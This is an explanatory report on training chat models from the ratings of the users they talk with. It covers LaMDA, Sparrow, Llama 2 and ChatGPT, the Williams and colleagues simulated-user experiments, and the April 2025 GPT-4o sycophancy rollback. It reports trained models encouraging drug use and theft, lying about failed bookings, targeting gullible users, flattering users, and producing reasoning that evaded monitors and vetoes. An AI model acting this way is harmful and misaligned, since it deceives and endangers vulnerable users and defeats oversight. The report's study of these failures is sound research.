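For most of its LaMDA data, Google had different crowdworkers chat with the model and rate its replies. In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns with the model. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Three other workers judged the safety of each reply in a further 8,000 conversations of five to ten turns. These raters could see the conversation leading up to a reply, so any warmth the first worker had shown might still have influenced them.

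The roles of user and rater overlapped when Google taught LaMDA to back up its factual claims. In some of that work, the person chatting with the model also decided whether each statement needed checking, looked up the facts and rewrote the reply. In the rest, workers did these checks and rewrites while reading old conversations. Google trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning. The model learned to predict the quality and safety ratings, and the system used these predictions to discard unsafe candidate replies and rank the others.

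*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two arrangements DeepMind used for its chat model Sparrow. In one, the preference task, a rater read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several continuations. The model generated candidates for the user's lines as well as its own, and the rater chose among them for both. Raters therefore steered the conversation but revealed nothing about themselves to the model except through their choices, so this arrangement is close to rater separation.

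In Sparrow's other task, participants talked with the model, tried to make it break a particular rule, and then judged whether it had. Goodwill could most easily affect this kind of judgement, because it was absolute and came from someone who had just been in the conversation. But the participants were trying to catch the model misbehaving, and they answered a narrow question. Sparrow's 23 rules also covered some methods of building or exploiting a relationship. One prohibited claiming feelings or preferences, and another prohibited threats.

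For the first version of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) started with conversations between its AI trainers and the chatbot. The company picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether the trainer who ranked the replies had also held the conversation. Either way, the alternatives had not appeared in the original chat.

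According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen reply was. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons this way. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 in Anthropic's data by Meta's count, so annotators presumably often kept talking after their first choice. Meta also trained its reward models partly on Anthropic's data, so the choices of Anthropic's workers influenced Llama 2 as well.

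| System and task | Who wrote the user's messages | Who judged | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, quality and safety | Crowdworkers | Other crowdworkers | Labels on single replies |
| LaMDA, factual claims | Crowdworkers | The same worker or a later reader | Approval or a corrected reply |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Choice between two replies |
| Sparrow, preferences | The model | Raters who only chose | Best of several continuations |
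| Sparrow, rule-breaking | Participants | The same participants | Whether the model broke a rule |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | AI trainers | AI trainers, possibly the same ones | Ranking of several replies |
| Llama 2 | Annotators | The same annotators | Choice between two replies, with its strength |

Rater separation was therefore common in early chat training but far from universal, and both arrangements remained in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process similar to Llama 2's, in which annotators could also edit their chosen reply or ask the model to improve it. For NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers took prompts from logs of real chats and had three to five independent annotators compare new replies to each prompt.

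### Why goodwill drops out of a comparison

Anthropic's workers could in principle have grown fond of the model and rewarded it for that. Because they judged responses by comparing them, their fondness would have raised the model's reward less than one might expect. This is an inference from the formula for comparisons, and none of these companies tested it. Meta says it chose comparisons mainly to collect more diverse prompts.

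Both replies at a turn follow the same conversation. Like a rater's mood, goodwill from earlier turns therefore cancels out if it raises both scores equally. If the replies score 3 and 2, the worker picks the higher-scoring one with probability σ(3 − 2), or 0.73. If goodwill adds two points to each score, the probability is σ(5 − 4), which is still 0.73.

Now suppose the worker sees only the first reply and gives it a thumbs-up with probability σ(score − 3). Two points of goodwill raise that probability from 0.50 to 0.88, although the reply is no better.

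The goodwill also cancels when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that if the developer instead trains it to reproduce absolute ratings, the loss does depend on an amount shared by all replies to a prompt, and training pulls the model's scores towards the inflated ratings. Thumbs data has the same problem. If friendly chats tend to contain friendly replies, the reward model may fit the extra approval by scoring friendly wording higher.

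A reward model trained on comparisons can't tell whether both replies in a conversation were excellent or both were poor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging such a model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how well its scores work in practice.

An equal bonus for every reply also cancels in some variants of the formula. Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap when annotators strongly preferred one reply, which pushed the reward model to score the two further apart, but the loss still depended only on the gap. Sparrow's reward model converted the scores of several candidates into choice probabilities, and an equal bonus would cancel there too. But DeepMind also let raters mark all the candidates as poor, and training then pushed the candidates' scores below zero. A rater who felt goodwill towards the model might have used that option less often,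 and that effect would not cancel.

Comparisons also weaken the incentive that comes from selection. Anthropic compared two models by having a worker talk to both at once, with each model supplying one of the two replies at every turn. If one model's charming remark put the worker in a good mood, the other model benefited equally at the next turn. That mood would therefore not give the more charming model a higher win rate, though a preference for the remark itself could.

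### Where the cancellation fails

Goodwill cancels only if it raises both scores equally. Suppose a worker with no attachment to the model values a plain reply at 3 points and a warmer but less useful one at 2. That worker picks the warm reply with probability 0.27. An attached worker might add half a point to the plain reply and two points to the warm one, for scores of 3.5 and 4. The half point added to both cancels, but the extra 1.5 points for the warm reply raise the probability of choosing it to 0.62.

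A reward model trained on such choices would learn to score warm replies highly in conversations that are already warm. Reinforcement learning would then make the chat model warmer in those conversations. If each reply earned only its own reward, training would not reward the model for creating the attachment. But the next version would be warmer, the workers might become more attached to it, and their choices might lean further towards warmth. Anthropic's online phase, with its weekly updates and small group of regular workers, had the conditions for such a loop, although Bai and colleagues don't report one.

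Tailored agreement doesn't cancel out either. If a worker mentions a political opinion and only one of the two replies endorses it, that reply has an advantage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a modest overall preference for agreement in Anthropic's data, conclude that the size and even the direction of the pressure towards agreement depend on the topic, whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to other views and how the developer collected the judgements. So a worker's double role may matter a lot in an argument about morals but very little in a request for a recipe.

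Users can also misjudge how much a model helped them without being attached to it. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with help from different models. They rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the others, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with TextDavinci and with a smaller model trained to follow instructions. The researchers suspected that confident, fluent misinformation had seemed helpful. That would be content-mediated influence, and it wouldn't cancel out in a comparison because two fluent replies need not be equally misleading.

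Outside raters also miss things. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared ratings of empathetic chatbots by people who had talked with them and by people who had only read the conversations. The readers' ratings did not match the participants' experience well, and the readers agreed poorly with each other. The paper recommended relying on participants where possible. When a chatbot is supposed to comfort people, the participant's feelings are part of what the developer wants to measure, so it is hard to separate legitimate satisfaction from the goodwill that rater separation is meant to exclude.

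### Other limits on a relationship in 2022

Crowdworkers had little opportunity to become attached to the model. They made about four choices per conversation, so a charming remark could affect only a few later choices. The model kept no record of earlier conversations, so it could not recognize a worker who remembered it. Several versions were often in use at once, which made it harder for workers to get to know any one of them.

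Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied most of the data, earned a fixed amount per task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quick conversations. Workers could also invent the problems they brought to the model, and a person asking for advice about an imaginary divorce is less likely to depend on the answer.

Anthropic's instructions to workers encouraged some kinds of charm and discouraged others. They said that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and that someone in a difficult personal situation might need empathy. A practical question called for a concise answer without irrelevant chatter. One sample reply, about introducing a dog to a cat, mentioned the assistant's own pets and its son Cody, an expert on animals. The instructions called this misleading and dishonest because an AI assistant should not claim to have a life of its own. A worker who followed them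 would have given lower ratings to replies in which the model invented a personal life, which is an easy way for it to seem like a friend.

Anthropic's reinforcement learning removed most of the remaining incentive to manipulate because the chat model wrote single replies to fixed conversations and a reward model scored them, as with InstructGPT. The training used 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and 369,000 written by another language model.

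Sparrow's training was closer to a real conversation because the model continued dialogues of up to 12 statements, playing both user and assistant. But DeepMind treated each statement as a separate episode with its own reward, so a remark got no credit for raising the scores of later statements. The "user" the model might have charmed was also another copy of itself.

Sample replies from Anthropic's trained model are sometimes restrained and sometimes warm. When asked to flirt, the model replied that it was just an AI assistant and lacked the capability. In a reply about depression, it recommended professional help, sleep and exercise, then added, "I truly care about you and want to see you happy and healthy." The conversation was a single exchange, so an earlier bond can't explain that sentence. The workers may have liked replies that sounded caring, and a reader who had never spoken to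 the model might have liked them too.

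## What happened when models were trained on simulated users' thumbs-up

Anthropic's crowdworkers rated the model they were chatting with, but they judged replies in pairs, and the model had little information about them. Williams and colleagues instead trained chat models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and in one setting the model also received notes on each user's life and character. The models learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and endorse extreme political views.

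A gameable user is one who gives good ratings to harmful behaviour under some conditions. Feedback gaming is a broader term for getting good ratings by means the designers would not endorse. Williams and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### The training loop

Each round of training had five steps:

1. The current chat model replied to a large batch of simulated users, each with a different opening prompt.
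2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. A conversation's score was the average of its ratings.
3. The best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations got a thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth a thumbs-down. The team discarded the rest.
4. The chat model trained once on the labelled conversations.
5. The updated model started the next round.

In the standard set-up, the team drew 160 prompts per environment, which gave ten conversations with each label. It derived the thumbs ratings from scores because language models were very bad at simulating users who click a button only occasionally.

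The fourth step used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from single labelled replies. Let d be the logarithm of how much more probable a reply has become than it was under a fixed reference model, and let z be an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. Leaving out the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the loss is

thumbs-up: 1 − σ(β(d − z))

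thumbs-down: 1 − σ(β(z − d))

Training makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, a reply the model has already learned to favour strongly has little further effect. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

A user who rates everything generously makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it told that user. This generosity can cancel out in a pairwise comparison, but it doesn't here because conversations with different users are judged against each other when labels are assigned.

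### Four settings and what the models learned

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening prompts for four settings, which the team divided into 28 narrower topics such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. No prompt appeared twice in the same run.

| Setting | Opening prompts | Model turns per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes |
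| Booking-assistance | 12,800 | 2 | To hide failed bookings or talk users out of booking |
| Action-advice | 25,600 | 2 | To nudge undecided users towards harmful acts |
| Political-questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main chat model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It had already been safety-trained, and its initial behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some cases in action-advice. KTO could reinforce better-scoring behaviour only if the model happened to produce it. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

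In therapy-talk, the user describes a temptation and wants approval. One invented user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing against future winnings, and advised the user on how to hide it.

In booking-assistance, the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this. The model's instructions said that the user would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it, so the model didn't have to work that out. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to question whether the user should book at all. This is similar to Lang and colleagues' CUDA example.

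In action-advice, simulated users are undecided about something harmful, such as starting to smoke or skipping medication. After the model's first reply, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Since the score averages both turns, the first reply gets credit for the second rating. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action. This comes closest to the market stall example, but the user's mood improves because of something they did, not because they have grown fond of the model.

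In the political-questions environment, the model guessed the user's politics from the wording of a question. Its agreement with users was already high before training and rose further, including with alt-right users.

Training three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model also made harmful behaviour much more common, so the result was not peculiar to Llama.

### Singling out 2% of users

Not everyone who seeks help with an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so for therapy-talk the team mixed gameable users with users who preferred honest advice. The two groups differed in how they rated replies and in the notes the model received about them. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

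The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to treat everyone else appropriately, even when only 2% of users were gameable. Lowering the percentage barely changed how harmfully it treated the gameable users. In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. For example, a language model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text is about Paris.

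One comparison tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same invented user, Pedro, who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was considering taking some to get through a week of work. When the notes described Pedro as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model urged him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation.

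The cue didn't have to be about gullibility. In further tests, half the users were gameable and the team changed what set them apart:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users.
- **Clear messages without notes.** The model had only the user's message, but the message showed fairly clearly whether the user wanted encouragement. It again learned faster than with notes about gullibility.
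- **Ambiguous messages without notes.** The model struggled to tell the groups apart when it replied once, but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns.
- **Identical openings.** Only the user's later messages could give the difference away. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible made the model more careful at first, and so slower to discover harmful replies that scored well.

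A simple calculation shows why the cue matters so much when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains G points with a gameable user and loses L points with anyone else. If the model's evidence puts the chance that a user is gameable at p, the harmful reply scores better on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

With equal gains and losses, p, the probability that a user is gameable, has to exceed one half. If only 2% of users are gameable, a cue can raise p that far only if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The cues in this experiment were unusually clear because Claude wrote the notes to specification. Real people's traits overlap more, but real users also write far more than a few lines of notes, which gives a model more text in which to find cues.

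### Mixing in safety data

The team first tried to keep training the model to be safe by adding examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or the similar PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. It split each comparison into a thumbs-up example and a thumbs-down example. Harmful behaviour fell slightly in some settings but remained common, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

This is less surprising given how specific the harmful behaviour was. The safety examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests in general, while the simulated users kept rewarding it for encouraging them in a particular kind of conversation. A model can do well on both by behaving differently in the two situations.

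### Letting another model veto bad examples

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to read the conversations selected for training and reject those in which the chat model had behaved harmfully. The team tried giving the judge a short general instruction, a five-point scale of harm, and a long list of principles, one of which was to reject replies intended to build a personal relationship with the user. The team also tried using rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them, and combined this with the five-point scale.

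Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem. They failed in two ways.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge flagged most harmful replies, but the chat model still learned to produce them. In therapy-talk, the judge eventually rejected almost 100% of conversations. The model had trained only on borderline replies that passed, but the slightly more encouraging of these had scored higher, and the model extended that pattern to replies the judge rejected. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough. Developers would also have to make sure that slightly worse harmless replies do not consistently get higher ratings than better ones.

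In the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. The team had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding errors counted as deception. The judge caught lies about bookings, so the chat model learned to discourage users from booking. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the model said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user might never suspect this advice, though they would eventually discover a false booking.

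In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) compared fixing the manipulation to whack-a-mole. The incentive to manipulate remains after each fix, so the manipulation may return in a form that is harder to notice.

The veto experiments also show why adding an outside judge is a weaker safeguard than replacing the user as rater. The judge could only reject conversations, so the simulated users' ratings still decided which of the remaining ones the model was trained to imitate. If outside raters had supplied the ratings, the user's wish for encouragement would not have affected how the conversations were ranked.

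### Why standard tests missed the change

The team ran the trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test uses 1,070 quiz questions and measures whether a model changes its answer when the user suggests one. The other measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive when the user says they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each.

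Most scores barely changed, though they rose slightly for the therapy-talk and political-questions models whose users were all gameable. Scores for the therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users did not change. The action-advice model became less sycophantic by these measures while it was steering more users towards harm. Mixing in safety data also improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk largely intact, so a developer relying on the tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

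The harmful behaviour spread beyond the training prompts to topics that the team had held back, and sometimes to other settings. The action-advice model, for example, consistently lied about bookings. The tests did not detect this because they contained nothing to suggest that the model was talking to a gameable user.

A reader of the forum post asked whether developers could run safety tests with each user's stored memory included. Williams and colleagues thought this could be done periodically without much expense and would catch some harmful behaviour, but probably not all of it, since their vetoes had also missed some. They guessed that adding the notes about dependence to the standard tests would make the scores much worse. At Carroll's talk, someone suggested training a model to identify gameable users and excluding their ratings. Carroll replied that the traits that made a user vulnerable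 sometimes appeared in the chat model's own reasoning, but he hadn't worked out whether this would help.

### What the models wrote in their scratchpads

The team also asked trained models to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The models had not used a scratchpad in training. Their reasoning almost never led them away from a harmful reply and usually justified the reply as good for the user.

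According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. The model still recommended it in nearly every case, and the team found one reply out of 20 in which its reasoning led it to advise against the drug. In one scratchpad, the model called the doctors wrong, and in another it misread the notes as saying that the user would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Howe and Carroll (2025) used a similar training method in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* and found that such reasoning could lead a small monitoring model to approve answers that it had correctly flagged when it saw the answers alone.

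The model wrote about relationships in some scratchpads. In one, about a user who wanted to buy a handbag costing more than a month's rent, it said it wanted "to build a strong and dependent relationship". This is not direct evidence that training on user ratings teaches a model to cultivate dependence, because conversations in therapy-talk ended after one reply, so making a user dependent could not have increased the model's reward. The model may have picked up the idea from stories about manipulative therapists in its pretraining text, or from the instruction to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal. The team also warns that a scratchpad may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

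### How much the simulation decided in advance

The simulated users wanted harmful replies because they were instructed to. In the overspending case, gameable users were instructed to want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and other users were instructed to want the opposite. That training on such ratings produced encouragement is therefore not very surprising. The more informative results are how easily safety training was overridden, how small the gameable group could be and how little the remedies helped.

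Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful acts that reliably make people happier. They wanted to show that manipulation could emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users sometimes rate harmful replies highly. Users may do this because they like hearing their own views confirmed, because they rate a reply before its bad effects appear, because they can't see what the assistant did, or on purpose. Testing this on real people would have meant repeatedly deploying models that might encourage addictions, which would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

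Williams and colleagues told a reader that user feedback reliably led to manipulation in their simulations, which suggests that it can with real users.

The experiment provides less evidence about relationships because conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly over the shorter ones. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

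Except in action-advice, the models mostly used content-mediated influence. In therapy-talk, for example, a gameable user liked encouragement from the outset, and a new reader with the same tastes would have rated the text just as highly. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" partly because "tampering" suggested deeper and more lasting changes to the user, such as changes to their preferences. The model's advantage in being rated by the user was that it had information about its rater.

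The notes about each user were partly a substitute for what a model might learn over a very long conversation. The experiments therefore show how a model could exploit what it has learned about someone, but not whether it would learn to get people to reveal things about themselves, or to win their trust, to exploit them later.

### Larger models were safer in one setting and worse in two

The closest replication is by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each setting, half the users were gameable. In action-advice and political-questions, the model had to recognise the gameable users from how they wrote, for instance how much they seemed to want validation.

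They replaced KTO with GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, here five, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A user's tendency to rate every reply highly therefore cancels out, as it would if the user compared replies directly, but a gameable user's preference for encouragement still affects which replies become more probable.

Harmful targeting still emerged, though not in every model. Eshuijs and colleagues measured it as the gap in how harmfully a model treated gameable users compared with other users. They correlated each model's largest gap during training with its size and with its score on a sycophancy test given before training. Higher scores on this test mean less sycophancy.

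| Setting | Correlation of the gap with model size | Correlation of the gap with the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-talk and more in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy-talk only after explicit notes about vulnerability replaced the hints in the user's writing style. Larger models seem to take more care when told openly that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a subtle wish for validation. This fits the earlier suspicion that the word "gullible" had made Llama more cautious.

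Safety training accounted for the protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Of seven safety tests, only the sycophancy test was useful for predicting how harmful the models became, and its correlation was statistically significant only in action-advice. The models' behaviour before training was also a poor predictor.

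The difference in algorithms may explain why the original experiment found harm so readily. KTO trained on the extremes of a large pool, so a single unusual reply could enter the training data if it scored well enough. Gameable users could also be overrepresented in that data. If they make up 2% of the pool and only the top 6.25% of conversations get a thumbs-up, their conversations can make up almost a third of that top group. With GRPO, training can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model produces one in its five attempts at a prompt, which a well-trained model rarely does. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so this explanation remains an inference. Their users were also simulated, and the model that supplied the ratings agreed poorly with a second language model used to check it.

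### When the judge is an audience

A model can also be trained on simulated people's approval without information about who they are. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each, and the model trained on the version the majority preferred. The model was told nothing about any of these people, so it couldn't tailor a message to an individual.

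Training still made harmful content more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The two exceptions were both in another model's posts, which contained less disinformation after training. Real people who were shown pairs of sales pitches written before and after training preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 choices.

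These judges were in much the same position as outside raters, and training could still reward exaggerations that appealed to most of them.

### Evidence from real users

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on real people's ratings. In 2023, participants chatted with language models and rated their replies. The researchers used these ratings to train one version of Llama 3.1 on everyone's preferences and another that also learned a separate representation of each participant. Two years later, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, chatted with four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original model, and a model that had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

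People preferred both trained versions to the other two models. Training had also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship. This is more direct evidence about relationships than the therapy-talk scratchpads, because real people rated models they had talked with. But no version was trained on outside raters' judgements of the same conversations, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to users being the judges.

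Learning each person's preferences separately added little beyond training on everyone's preferences together. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of models targeting individuals, at least for this method and a modest number of ratings per person. But the participants were not selected for vulnerability, and an average over 530 people could hide a large effect on a few of them.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but were much worse at predicting individual choices. They also raised different topics from the real users and behaved differently over several turns. Simulated users may therefore show roughly which way ratings push a model, but are a poor guide to how a particular person would respond as a conversation develops, which matters most for a relationship.

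Real users can also teach a model harmless habits of this sort. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to earn "Love" reactions started overusing the phrase "bye, sending love!"

Thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude suggests that some real people give gameable ratings too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for three kinds of conversation in which the assistant might be undermining the user's own judgement: those that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user left moral judgements to the assistant, and those in which the user left it personal decisions. All three received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

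Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them. They were well below average where users had gone against their own values by acting on the assistant's advice or adopting its moral judgements. Users often expressed regret in those conversations, so some did rate the assistant lower once they had noticed the harm. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the data can't show how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them.

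## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

The Claude data shows how people rated conversations, but not what a model would learn from those ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the training of GPT-4o, then the app's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

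### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce flattery, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) late that night. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

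Users had quickly begun testing how far the flattery went. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in To Vima, describes a user asking, "am I one of the smartest, kindest, most morally correct people ever to live?" ChatGPT answered that, judging by the user's questions and thoughtfulness, they might be closer to that than they realised.

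OpenAI was also worried about less comical behaviour. It said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. These reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data.

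OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can be harmful in combination. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. The net penalty for flattery is 0.6 points with one change and 0.2 with two. With all three, flattery gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests would miss a reversal like this. The company has not published the real weights.

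Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, also suspected memory. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is less clear on this point because it describes the ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models.

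Users also influenced GPT-4o's training by choosing between replies. ChatGPT showed them pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", and some warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. Such training rewards flattery whenever users prefer the more flattering reply.

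These comparisons may help explain why the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot have caused the flattery in March.

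### Users also judged the finished model

Before launching an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, a form of selection in which it gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the April decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on a handful that had scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

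The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

Users therefore judged the model twice, first through the training reward and then through the A/B test. The second judgement was a poor check on the first. If people give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter, and similar people will probably like that model in an A/B test.

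OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A relationship could affect these measures differently:

- **Side-by-side preferences.** General fondness for the assistant cancels out here.
- **Thumbs ratings.** Each group of users knows only its own version. If one version makes people fond of it, only that version's ratings benefit.
- **Daily return.** This measure spans many conversations. Charming someone on Monday can improve Tuesday's figures, even if training rewarded every reply separately.

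Nobody has shown that fondness contributed to HH's win. People also return to a product because it is useful, and OpenAI's spokesperson gave that as the reason for tracking this figure.

Separating raters from users doesn't explain why the expert testers noticed the problem, because they had talked with the model too. But they were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines well, and their job was to assess the model rather than get help from it.

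### Strong evidence about flattery, weak evidence about relationships

The update is valuable evidence because it happened in a real product with about 500 million weekly users. ChatGPT's users gave their own ratings, whereas Williams and colleagues had to tell their simulated users what to like. OpenAI also blamed its own feedback methods, though it had little commercial reason to do so. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

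OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed. To measure the effect of the thumbs signal, it would have had to train the same model with and without that signal. It also did not disclose where its primary reward signal came from. Outside raters may have kept sycophancy in check, but fixed rules or an AI grader could have done so instead.

The flattery also appears to have been general. There is no published evidence that the model singled out gameable users, or that it praised people early in a conversation to get better ratings later. The reply about the "smartest, kindest" person appealed to what the model had seen of the user, but the user had asked for a compliment. The flattery's influence was mostly content-mediated, though outside raters would probably still have rewarded it less. The update therefore supports separating raters from users as a protection against flattery,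 but it doesn't show that training on users' ratings leads a model to cultivate relationships.

In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put much more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could penalise praise that people enjoy at first and later find irritating or harmful. But someone who has grown attached to an assistant may still report high satisfaction months later, so the measure could also strengthen the incentive to build a relationship. The effect would depend on how OpenAI measures satisfaction and whether it discounts satisfaction that comes from attachment.

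### New launch checks and continued use of user feedback

At the time of the update, OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users opt in to trying models early.

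These checks let OpenAI's staff overrule users' judgment, but they don't change the training reward. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an outside judge with a veto could not reliably prevent harm while replies were still ranked by users' ratings.
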